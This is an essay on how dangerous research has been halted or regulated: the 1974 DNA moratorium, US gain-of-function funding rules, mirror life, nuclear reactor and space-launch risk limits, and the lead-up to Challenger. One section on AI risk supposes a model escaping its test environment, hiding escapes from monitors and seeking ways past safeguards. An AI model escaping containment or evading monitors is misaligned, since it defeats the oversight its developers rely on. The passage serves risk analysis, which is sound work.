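In 1974 biologists halted some of their most promising experiments without a law, a treaty or any inspections. Over the following decades, the power to stop dangerous experiments in the United States passed from scientists to the federal agencies that fund their research. The government reviewed only four projects under its strictest rules for altered pathogens between 2017 and early 2025, but it suspended 40 projects later in 2025.

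### The moratorium of 1974

By the early 1970s, biologists could make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA out of one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They had made frog DNA multiply inside a common gut bacterium, but nobody knew what a bacterium with foreign genes might do if it escaped from a laboratory.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, brought together seven scientists in April 1974 to discuss the danger of recombinant DNA research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter in *Science*. The 11 signatories formed a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and some had helped to invent the recombinant DNA technique. They asked researchers to postpone two kinds of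 experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

The committee could not punish anyone who ignored its request, and many scientists protested. A single laboratory could have broken the halt by carrying on, which is the danger in the unilateralist's curse. Yet the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed it. The halt probably held because few laboratories had mastered the technique and because researchers could see how it would end, since the letter called for an international conference to assess the hazards and work out how to contain them.

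About 150 scientists met for this purpose in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and other observers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records their agreement that researchers should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design and match its strictness as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

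Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a host bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory. The conference participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each group to a level of containment. Low-risk experiments could resume with simple precautions, while riskier ones had to wait for better-equipped laboratories. The participants thought some experiments were too dangerous for any existing facility. They disagreed about the size of many risks and expected later research to show that some of their fears were exaggerated, which would allow laboratories to relax the precautions.

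Most of the people who set the terms for restarting wanted to restart, as at OpenAI in 2026. But an outside body, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), soon began enforcing the biologists' rules. NIH, the largest public funder of medical research, turned them into guidelines for recombinant DNA work. Following the guidelines is a condition of NIH grants, so an institution that breaks them can lose funding (NIH, 2026). In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and reduce administrative requirements for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

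### The funding pause and the framework of 2017

The next halt came from the government and concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. These experiments can help researchers predict how a virus will evolve and design vaccines against it. But if an altered virus escaped, it could start a pandemic.

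In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments with the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Two influenza projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 kept their grants but had to spend the money on other work, according to the Department of Health and Human Services.

The pause lasted just over three years, until December 2017, when HHS adopted its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), known as P3CO, for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. Feedstuffs quotes Francis Collins, then director of NIH, defending the research as important for developing countermeasures against fast-changing pathogens.

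P3CO applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death in many of them. It was "enhanced" if someone had made it more transmissible or more virulent. Pathogens found in nature did not count, and the framework also exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development.

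A scientist first applied for a grant in the usual way, often to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH. Independent experts judged the scientific merit of the proposal. If they approved it, the funding agency decided whether the work could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If so, the agency sent the proposal to HHS with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. A departmental group with expertise in fields such as biosafety, law, ethics and public health then applied eight criteria:

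1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible method would answer the same question equally well at less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
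6. The researchers are expected to communicate their results responsibly.
7. The form of funding allows oversight throughout the project.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion was presumably meant to stop scientists from creating a threat that nature would never produce, although it seems to favour dangerous work. The fourth ruled out a dangerous experiment only if a safer alternative was "equally efficacious". A harmless substitute for the virus that could answer most of a question about transmission would not meet that standard. Reviewers could still count the substitute against the proposal when they weighed risks and benefits, but the framework did not specify how large a benefit would justify a given risk.

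If a project failed any of the eight criteria, the group had to recommend against funding it. This rule was close to a stopping criterion, and it put the burden of proof on those who wanted the research. But the recommendation was not binding, and the funding agency made the final decision after considering it.

### Four reviews

The group reviewed four projects in all. In 2018 NIAID referred to it the two influenza projects that the pause had interrupted. The group found that no safer method would work and accepted both projects, with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. NIAID released the money in 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

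The reviewers turned down the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two projects. One, referred in 2019, belonged to a network of influenza research centres. NIAID removed the enhanced-pathogen work and funded the rest. The other, referred in 2024, consisted mainly of such work, and NIAID did not fund the project. HHS has not published the proposal because it does not release details of unfunded research.

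The framework therefore did stop research, and NIAID followed the group's advice each time. The group reviewed few projects. Scientists may have proposed little work of this kind, perhaps because they expected a long review or a refusal. Funding officials may also have failed to refer projects that deserved review. The published record covers only the projects that reached the group, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

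Critics focused on the definitions. A pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent to trigger a review, so scientists could create a very dangerous one without review. For example, officials might not consider a virus highly virulent if it killed 0.5% of the people it infected, but it would kill 20 million people if it infected 4 billion.

The first decision also rested with the agency considering the grant. Its staff had already received a favourable scientific review of the proposal and might want the research to go ahead. IARPA's programme managers were in a similar position when they answered questions about the dangers of their own proposals.

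In February 2022, the government asked its biosecurity advisory board to assess whether the oversight worked (NSABB, 2023). PharmaNewsIntel reports that the board's draft recommendations included amending P3CO to send more research to federal review.

### From stricter review to a ban on funding

The Biden administration published a replacement in May 2024. It merged two sets of rules, one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and one for research whose results someone could easily misuse. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, note that the policy also barred federal funding for both kinds of research in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

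Universities prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which accused the previous administration of insufficient oversight. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

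Within two days, NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's plans for the 2024 policy and announced that NIH would accept no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June, NIH began ending such projects in countries of concern or where oversight was inadequate, and suspending the others. It refused to consider exceptions.

Staff at NIAID identified projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to a statement that OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate. The leadership in effect shifted the burden of proof, because a project that might be dangerous was now paused even if the specialists who knew it best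 thought it was not dangerous.

The suspensions probably stopped some harmless work. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is less likely than influenza to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH also halted some antibody research that had no direct connection with a pathogen.

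The 120 days passed without a new policy, so the suspensions lasted much longer than planned. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, called the delay "very disappointing" (Reason, 2025). The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers a project if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The 2017 framework listed almost the same seven outcomes, but only as reasons for reviewers to take extra care.

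Research that could potentially fall under the ban needs an outside review first.

| Question | P3CO, 2017 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which pathogens are covered? | Enhanced ones likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | Any that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment |
| Who first decides whether a project needs review? | The funding agency | The scientist, in a written statement that the institution and the agency check |
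| Who reviews it? | A group convened by HHS | A single body for all federal agencies |
| What must the reviewers establish? | That the project meets all eight criteria | That the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Who makes the final decision? | The funding agency | The funding agency |

The wider definition would cover the invented virus that kills 0.5% of the people it infects. Scientists who have already received funding must also halt their work immediately if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and tell the agency within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work needs no review. Those who break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

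The policy calls the review body an "independent third party", but the funding agencies set it up and government officials can sit on it. Its members must have no conflicts of interest. The body makes recommendations and has no express veto, but an agency would find it hard to justify funding a project that it has placed in the banned category.

The ban is not absolute. Under a footnote, officials should weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm, so two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment because they expect different benefits. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who supports stricter controls, as saying that agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert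 at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy's purpose is to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the broad definitions could shut down research the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting such work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This is the Asilomar approach, which assumes that almost any experiment can be adequately contained. Supporters of the ban can answer that some experiments are too risky under any containment. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) accepts the banned category but recommends that agencies define it with objective, published criteria.

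The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, although another passage allows 180. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, includes no such guidance from NIH. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the guidance and the review body exist.

### Mirror life

Gain-of-function rules mostly concern changes to pathogens that already exist. In December 2024, a group of scientists asked that no one create a new kind of organism.

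Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same forms, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed DNA. Chemists already make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be a whole organism built from such molecules, most plausibly a bacterium at first.

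The scientists published their warning in Science with a 299-page technical report, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shape, so it might infect people, animals and plants without provoking an effective defence. Natural predators and most medicines might also fail against it. It would find fewer usable nutrients, but the scientists concluded that a sufficiently robust mirror bacterium could still survive and spread.

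The 2024 paper "Confronting risks of mirror life" argued that nobody should create a mirror organism unless strong evidence showed that it would not be extremely dangerous. This puts the whole burden of proof on whoever wants to create the organism, before it exists. The warning was more persuasive because several of the scientists who wrote it had once held creating mirror life as a long-term research goal.

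Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a report in which RAND researchers reject the usual alternative for mirror life, which is to proceed carefully and stop if something goes wrong. They expect few reliable warning signs and think containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) adds that knowledge of how to reproduce and modify the organism could spread quickly once it existed.

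Scientists disagree about whether to ban mirror life, Huxiu reports. One reason for doubt is that the danger is still theoretical. The 2024 group thought that creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. A strict burden of proof may also be impossible to meet, since the most direct way to learn how a mirror bacterium behaves is to make one. Scientists could test separate mirror molecules, for instance on immune systems, but a critic could always reply that a living organism might behave differently. The proposal might therefore amount to a permanent ban in practice.

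A permanent ban on creating mirror organisms would give up little if researchers could get most of the benefits from mirror molecules alone. The scientists who warned about mirror life wanted useful work on these molecules to continue, but it is hard to decide when that work becomes a step towards a living organism. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor, and identifies a particular risk of impeding work on synthetic cells.

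The United States has adopted part of the proposal. A footnote in the July 2026 policy includes the creation of mirror organisms in the ban on federal funding. According to Huxiu, no government had yet passed a law against creating them. The RAND strategy, published 11 days after the policy, gives priority to agreement with other scientific powers, especially China, because any country or group that created mirror life could endanger everyone. It also favours openness, because secrecy might lead a rival to suspect a weapons programme and start its own.

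Mirror life is an unusually easy case for a halt because no company sells a product that depends on it, and scientists raised concerns years before anyone could build it. The 1974 moratorium was harder in one respect, because its supporters gave up experiments they could already do.

### Research that federal funders do not pay for

P3CO covered only research that HHS was considering for funding. The 2026 policy goes further, but its ban still depends on who pays.

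| Who pays, or what kind of work it is | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| A US federal agency | No dangerous gain-of-function research, and outside review of projects that could become it |
| A private donor, at an institution with federal grants for life sciences | The institution must assess the work and report it yearly if it is dangerous or potentially so |
| A private investor, at a company with no federal money | Nothing binding, though a lack of equivalent checks may count against later applications |
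| A foreign funder, at a foreign laboratory with no US money | Nothing |
| Anyone, for work done purely on a computer | No ban, unless the work involves a listed country, institution or person |

If a foundation pays a university to make a virus more transmissible, the university must report the project to its main federal funder, which treats the information as confidential where appropriate. The policy strongly encourages the university to have procedures for stopping such work, but a university that reports the project correctly can let it continue and still meet its obligations. A scientist turned down by a federal agency could therefore look for a private donor or move to another country.

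The exemption for computer work covers software that designs new pathogens. The policy would apply once a scientist sought federal money to make one of those pathogens in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group that monitors how AI and biology are developing together.

Federal rules on listed dangerous pathogens and toxins cover part of the gap, because they apply no matter who funds the research and the 2026 policy leaves them in force. But a list of known agents is poorly suited to organisms that nobody has made yet.

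Alina Chan, a molecular biologist, wants an independent regulator with authority over any research that could start a pandemic. In August 2026 she argued that neither the researchers nor the agencies that fund them should set and enforce the standard (quoted in The Defender, *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*). Such a regulator could stop the foundation's project and would have no research programme of its own to protect.

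The administration accepts that it cannot ban privately funded work without a new law, and a working group will study the options. If Congress copied the definitions in the 2026 policy, companies would face the same uncertainty about which experiments are forbidden, perhaps with heavier penalties. The law would also not apply to foreign laboratories.

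## Nuclear reactors and nuclear launches

The reviewers who applied the 2017 pathogen framework had to judge whether benefits justified risks, with no figure for either. Nuclear regulators have used figures for decades. In Britain, a limit on each person's yearly risk of death can rule out an activity. The United States uses numerical goals mainly to judge its own reactor rules, and under a 2019 memorandum it uses probabilities to determine who may approve launches of nuclear material into space.

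### Britain's limits on individual risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces these regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Regulators also apply the approach to other major industrial risks, though HSE notes that the limits sometimes differ. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes the general version.

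| Region | One person's yearly risk of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | The activity must stop unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in 1 million | The activity may continue if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
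| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in 1 million | The regulator usually asks for nothing more |

"As low as reasonably practicable" means that the operator must add a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose 1,000 people near a plant each have a 1 in 50,000 yearly risk of dying in an accident there, and a new barrier would halve that risk for 20 years. The barrier would prevent 1,000 × 20 × 1/100,000 = 0.2 deaths. If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. The operator would have to build the barrier if it cost £300,000, and probably if it cost £600,000, but not if it cost £20 million.

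The framework combines a risk threshold with a weighing of costs against benefits, two of the four kinds of test described at the start. The threshold is fixed, so it protects each person no matter how profitable the activity is. Weighing costs against benefits keeps operators from treating the threshold as a target.

Few activities come near the upper limits, so most decisions concern how far to reduce a risk that is already tolerable. In British construction, for example, about 1 in 21,000 workers died at work in 1999–2000. Public feeling can also outweigh the figures. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing providers of adventure activities, although the historic risk of death was low.

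### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, adopted its safety goals in 1986. They hold that nuclear power should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the two objectives that make this measurable:

- For an average person living within a mile of the site, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
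- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed for advanced reactors translates these into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. The first is 200 times lower than the British limit for the public, but the American figure is a goal, whereas the British limit is the most risk a regulator will normally tolerate.

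Deaths outside a plant are hard to predict because they depend on the weather, the local population and how quickly people evacuate. The NRC therefore also uses core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of operation that severely damage a reactor's core. In 1990 the commissioners endorsed a benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000. A hundred reactors at that level would have one such accident every 100 years on average. If the containment building around the reactor fails in at most one in ten of these accidents, a serious release of radiation from any one reactor should happen no more than once in 100,000 years.

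These substitutes were hard to derive. The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define the term. NRC staff spent years trying to define it and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would be far stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent.

The goals cover deaths but not contaminated land or lost homes, which were among the main consequences of the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. After Fukushima, NRC staff gave the commissioners the option of exploring a policy on property damage, but the commissioners chose to update the cost-benefit guidance instead.

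### From component failures to an accident frequency

Engineers calculate core damage frequency using fault trees. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If two parts must both fail, and they fail independently, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If either failure is enough, the engineer adds the probabilities, which is approximately correct when both are small.

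A simplified example, with invented failure rates, is a reactor that needs electricity to pump cooling water. It loses its outside supply once every 20 years on average. Either of two diesel generators can then run the pumps, but each fails on 2% of attempts. Both generators depend on one switch, which fails once in 10,000 attempts. The core overheats if the outside supply and the backup power both fail.

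1. Both generators fail: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
2. The backup power fails, because of the generators or the switch: 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.0005.
3. The core overheats: 0.05 per year × 0.0005 = 0.000025 per year, or once in 40,000 years.

The result is 25% of the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. But the benchmark covers every route to core damage, including fires, earthquakes and burst pipes. In 1985, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC, supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of such an objective. By that standard, this reactor needs better backup power.

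The calculation also assumes that the generators fail independently. Suppose that 10% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood. The shared cause alone disables both generators on 0.2% of attempts, and the core damage frequency rises to about once in 8,000 years, which is over the benchmark, even though each generator is as reliable as before. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima knocked out nearly all of the plant's backup generators at once.

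Real estimates can be this sensitive too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and the same owner. In the original calculations, an accident at Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was twice as likely.

An American plant over the benchmark does not have to close, but when its owner uses risk calculations to justify changing the plant or its operation, the NRC expects the change to lower the core damage frequency or leave it the same. The benchmark also affects what the NRC can demand. To require an improvement beyond what it considers adequate protection, the NRC must show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. Cutting the core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 a year or more clearly counts as substantial.

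### Who can refuse or shut down a reactor

No company may build or run a commercial power reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the applicant must show that the reactor is safe. One of the tests concerns design-basis accidents, which the plant's design must be able to withstand. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the newest rules require that a person at the edge of the site receive no more than 25 rem in two hours during such an accident. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year. For other accidents, the applicant must show that the design has several layers of protection and is safe enough by broader measures of risk.

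Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff review the application, and opponents can ask for a hearing. Up to five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, oversee the staff. A losing party can ask a federal court to review the decision.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sometimes refuses to license a reactor. In January 2022 it denied an application from Oklo, a start-up that wanted to build a small reactor in Idaho, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and its safety equipment. The NRC could deny the application without finding the reactor dangerous, and Oklo was free to apply again.

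The NRC can also shut down a plant it has already licensed. In March 1987 it ordered Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Neither reactor restarted until 1989.

Oklo failed to meet its burden of proof, and Peach Bottom's operators broke basic rules of conduct. Neither halt depended on a calculated risk above a limit, and a fault tree built from equipment failures would hardly capture the operators' misconduct. In 1990 the commissioners accepted that the quality of a plant's operation is vital to safety but harder to quantify than the other objectives. In the same decision they ruled that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Regulators still judge plant by plant whether a reactor is safe enough for a licence, based mostly on whether it complies with detailed engineering rules.

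### What the 2025 order has changed

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The order argues that the NRC has guarded against remote risks without proper regard for the harm of going without nuclear power. It notes that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. It tells the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power along with safety, and to decide on any new reactor within 18 months.

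A deadline alone does not shift the burden of proof, because the NRC can still refuse an inadequate application. But to do so, it needs reviewers who can find the application's weaknesses. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying that the agency has lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The new rule lets applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors, which could save reviewers time. The NRC says it will still review each application independently.

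The order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, a period that ended on 23 November 2026. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reported in May that the agency had completed five of 27 planned rules, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected some to be late. Several changes affect who examines a reactor and for how long:

- **Hearings.** A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for contested hearings, usually within an 18-month schedule for the most complex cases, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
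- **Expert advice.** The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that would limit the advisory committee to reviews required by law, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" issues. The NRC would no longer have to send it applications to renew licences. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.
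- **Measures of risk.** Under licensing rules completed in March, which Congress had asked for before the order, applicants propose their own measures of risk and their own targets, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. This suits unfamiliar designs, but it also gives the applicant more influence over the test.

American nuclear sites must keep radiation doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a requirement similar to Britain's. In July the NRC (2026) proposed to keep the limits but drop the second requirement, arguing that it adds cost without a measurable gain in safety. Sites would instead take stricter precautions as doses approached the limits, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026).

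Suppose a worker receives 2 rem a year, under the limit of 5, and a cheap shield would cut that to 1. The current rule would normally require the shield, but the proposed rule might not. If even small doses cause some cancers, as the model behind the current limits assumes, the shield is worth having. The order rejects that model as unscientific, but the NRC's proposal keeps the limits based on it.

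The president has no formal role in granting a licence, but can choose the commissioners and press them to change the rules. Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 and made Nieh chairman the following January.

### Nuclear launches under NSPM-20

Some spacecraft carry plutonium for heat and electricity, and a few have carried reactors. An accident during launch or re-entry could scatter radioactive material over people on the ground. For each mission, the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), known as NSPM-20, limits the probability that such an accident will expose any member of the public to a given dose of radiation.

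| Dose to any member of the public | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| More than 0.025 rem but less than 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

A separate set of triggers sorts the government's own launches into three tiers, and the tier determines who decides.

| Tier | What puts a launch in it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times a reference quantity from international transport rules | The head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
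| II | More material than that; or a probability of 1 in 1 million or more that someone receives 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor fuelled with low-enriched uranium | The head of the agency, after an outside safety review |
| III | A probability of 1 in 1 million or more that someone receives over 25 rem; or a reactor with any other nuclear fuel | The president, or the director of the White House science office for non-defence missions |

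Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel enriched to 20% or more could be useful for weapons, so a reactor that carries it is in Tier III even if its accident risk is tiny. For commercial launches, the Secretary of Transportation decides in every tier.

Suppose a government probe carries a small plutonium source and would otherwise belong in Tier I. Its launch has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident, and any release of plutonium has a 1 in 10 chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem. The remaining unknown is how often an accident would break open the plutonium's container.

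- At 1 in 2,000, the overall probability is 1/100 × 1/2,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 2 million. The agency head can approve the launch without the outside review.
- At 1 in 200, the probability is 1 in 200,000. The launch meets the safety limit of 1 in 100,000 but moves up to Tier III.
- At 1 in 20, the probability is 1 in 20,000, five times the limit.

The president could still approve even the last launch, because NSPM-20 directs officials to "seek to ensure" that missions meet the limits "as appropriate". The tiers therefore determine who decides, but don't set a level of risk at which a launch must be stopped. Dangerous launches go to the president, who answers to the whole country, while routine ones stay with people who know the mission.

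The outside review comes from a standing board with members from several agencies, including NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the American Institute of Physics, the board replaced panels that the government assembled for each mission. It looks for gaps in the safety analysis but does not carry out its own, and it has no veto. The sponsoring agency prepares the analysis that helps determine the launch's tier. An agency that wants to avoid going to the White House therefore has a reason to estimate a probability of 1 in 2 million rather than 1 in 900,000, and the board does not review Tier I launches.

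### Whether numerical limits can work for AI

Operating experience alone cannot establish that an accident is very rare. After n years without one, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free years. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 years in total and have had several core damage accidents. Engineers can still estimate the rate for a new plant from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough to measure.

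Frontier AI models have no comparable parts, and companies replace them within months. A fault tree for an AI system would also have to multiply the probabilities of failures that are probably not independent. Suppose a model escapes its isolated test environment in 1 of 100 runs, and monitors miss 1 escape in 20. If these failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in 1 of 2,000 runs. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If monitors miss half of the escapes, the figure rises to 1 in 200. Unlike a flood that threatens a reactor's backup generators, an AI agent may also search for a way past the second safeguard.

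Researchers have nevertheless begun to quantify AI risk. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They broke each attack into steps and estimated how the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage would vary with an AI system's test scores. These models are the closest the AI field has come to a fault tree, but their inputs are judgements by experts, and by AI systems imitating experts, rather than records of failures. The models also cover only deliberate misuse, not loss of control.

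In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the institute published the study, so their estimates of the risk could be equally wrong.

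Even with a reliable estimate of the risk, regulators would need the right kind of limit to compare it with. An epidemic that killed 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people, with a yearly probability of 1.5%, would give an average person a risk of about 1 in 5 million a year. British guidance would class that as broadly acceptable. But it also suggests that an accident at a single industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The epidemic's probability is 75 times that limit. Limits on the risk to each person suit a hazard that threatens a plant's neighbours. For AI, regulators would need a limit on the total harm from one event, and would have to decide whether it applied to each model, each company or the whole industry.

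Supporters of capability thresholds, including most AI companies, can point out that nuclear regulators also use substitutes for a direct estimate of risk. When the NRC judges a single plant, it usually uses core damage frequency rather than calculating deaths. But its staff first worked out how core damage frequency relates to deaths, and checked that plants meeting the substitute standard would also meet the health objectives. Nobody has done this for AI. Until someone does, a capability threshold is useful as a warning but cannot establish that a model below it is safe enough.

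Regulators can refuse a system before they have good estimates of how dangerous it is. The United States licensed power reactors for nearly two decades before a 1975 study gave it a method for calculating their risks. Until then, officials assumed that severe accidents could happen, required several barriers against them and favoured sites away from cities. An AI regulator could similarly assume that a model will try to escape, and refuse permission to train it unless the developer shows that its containment would hold. This would be expensive and might block some harmless models. It could also fail against a method of escape that nobody had imagined.

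Estimating the risk can still be useful. The NRC's advisory committee argued in 1987 that goals and risk calculations would make decisions more consistent, despite their errors. A developer who estimates the risk also has to reveal which assumptions matter most, such as how often monitors miss an escape. For the worst harms, though, an error in the reasoning behind an estimate may matter more than the estimate. HSE accepts that society may reject some hazards because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely.

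NSPM-20 may be easier to adapt to AI than a reactor limit, because some of its triggers don't depend on estimating a probability. The amount of radioactive material or the type of fuel can be enough to move a launch up a tier. Under a similar rule for AI, a company's managers might approve an ordinary model, but a model that could find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems would need an outside review, and one that could replace its developers' own researchers would need a government's permission. Independent testers would have to measure these abilities. Otherwise, developers would have the same reason as a space agency to stay just below the threshold.

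## Space shuttle launch decisions

NASA, the US space agency, relied on engineering judgement to decide shuttle launches, rather than comparing the probability of a disaster with a fixed limit. Those judgements passed up through a chain of reviews, and a contractor's refusal could stop a flight. On 27 January 1986 a contractor refused to approve the launch of the shuttle Challenger, then withdrew its refusal the same evening. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

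### The teleconference before Challenger

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments in Utah. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, the pressure widened the gap in the joint within about 0.6 seconds, and the rubber had to spring back fast enough to keep it sealed. Cold rubber springs back slowly. If hot gas got past both rings, it could burn through the joint.

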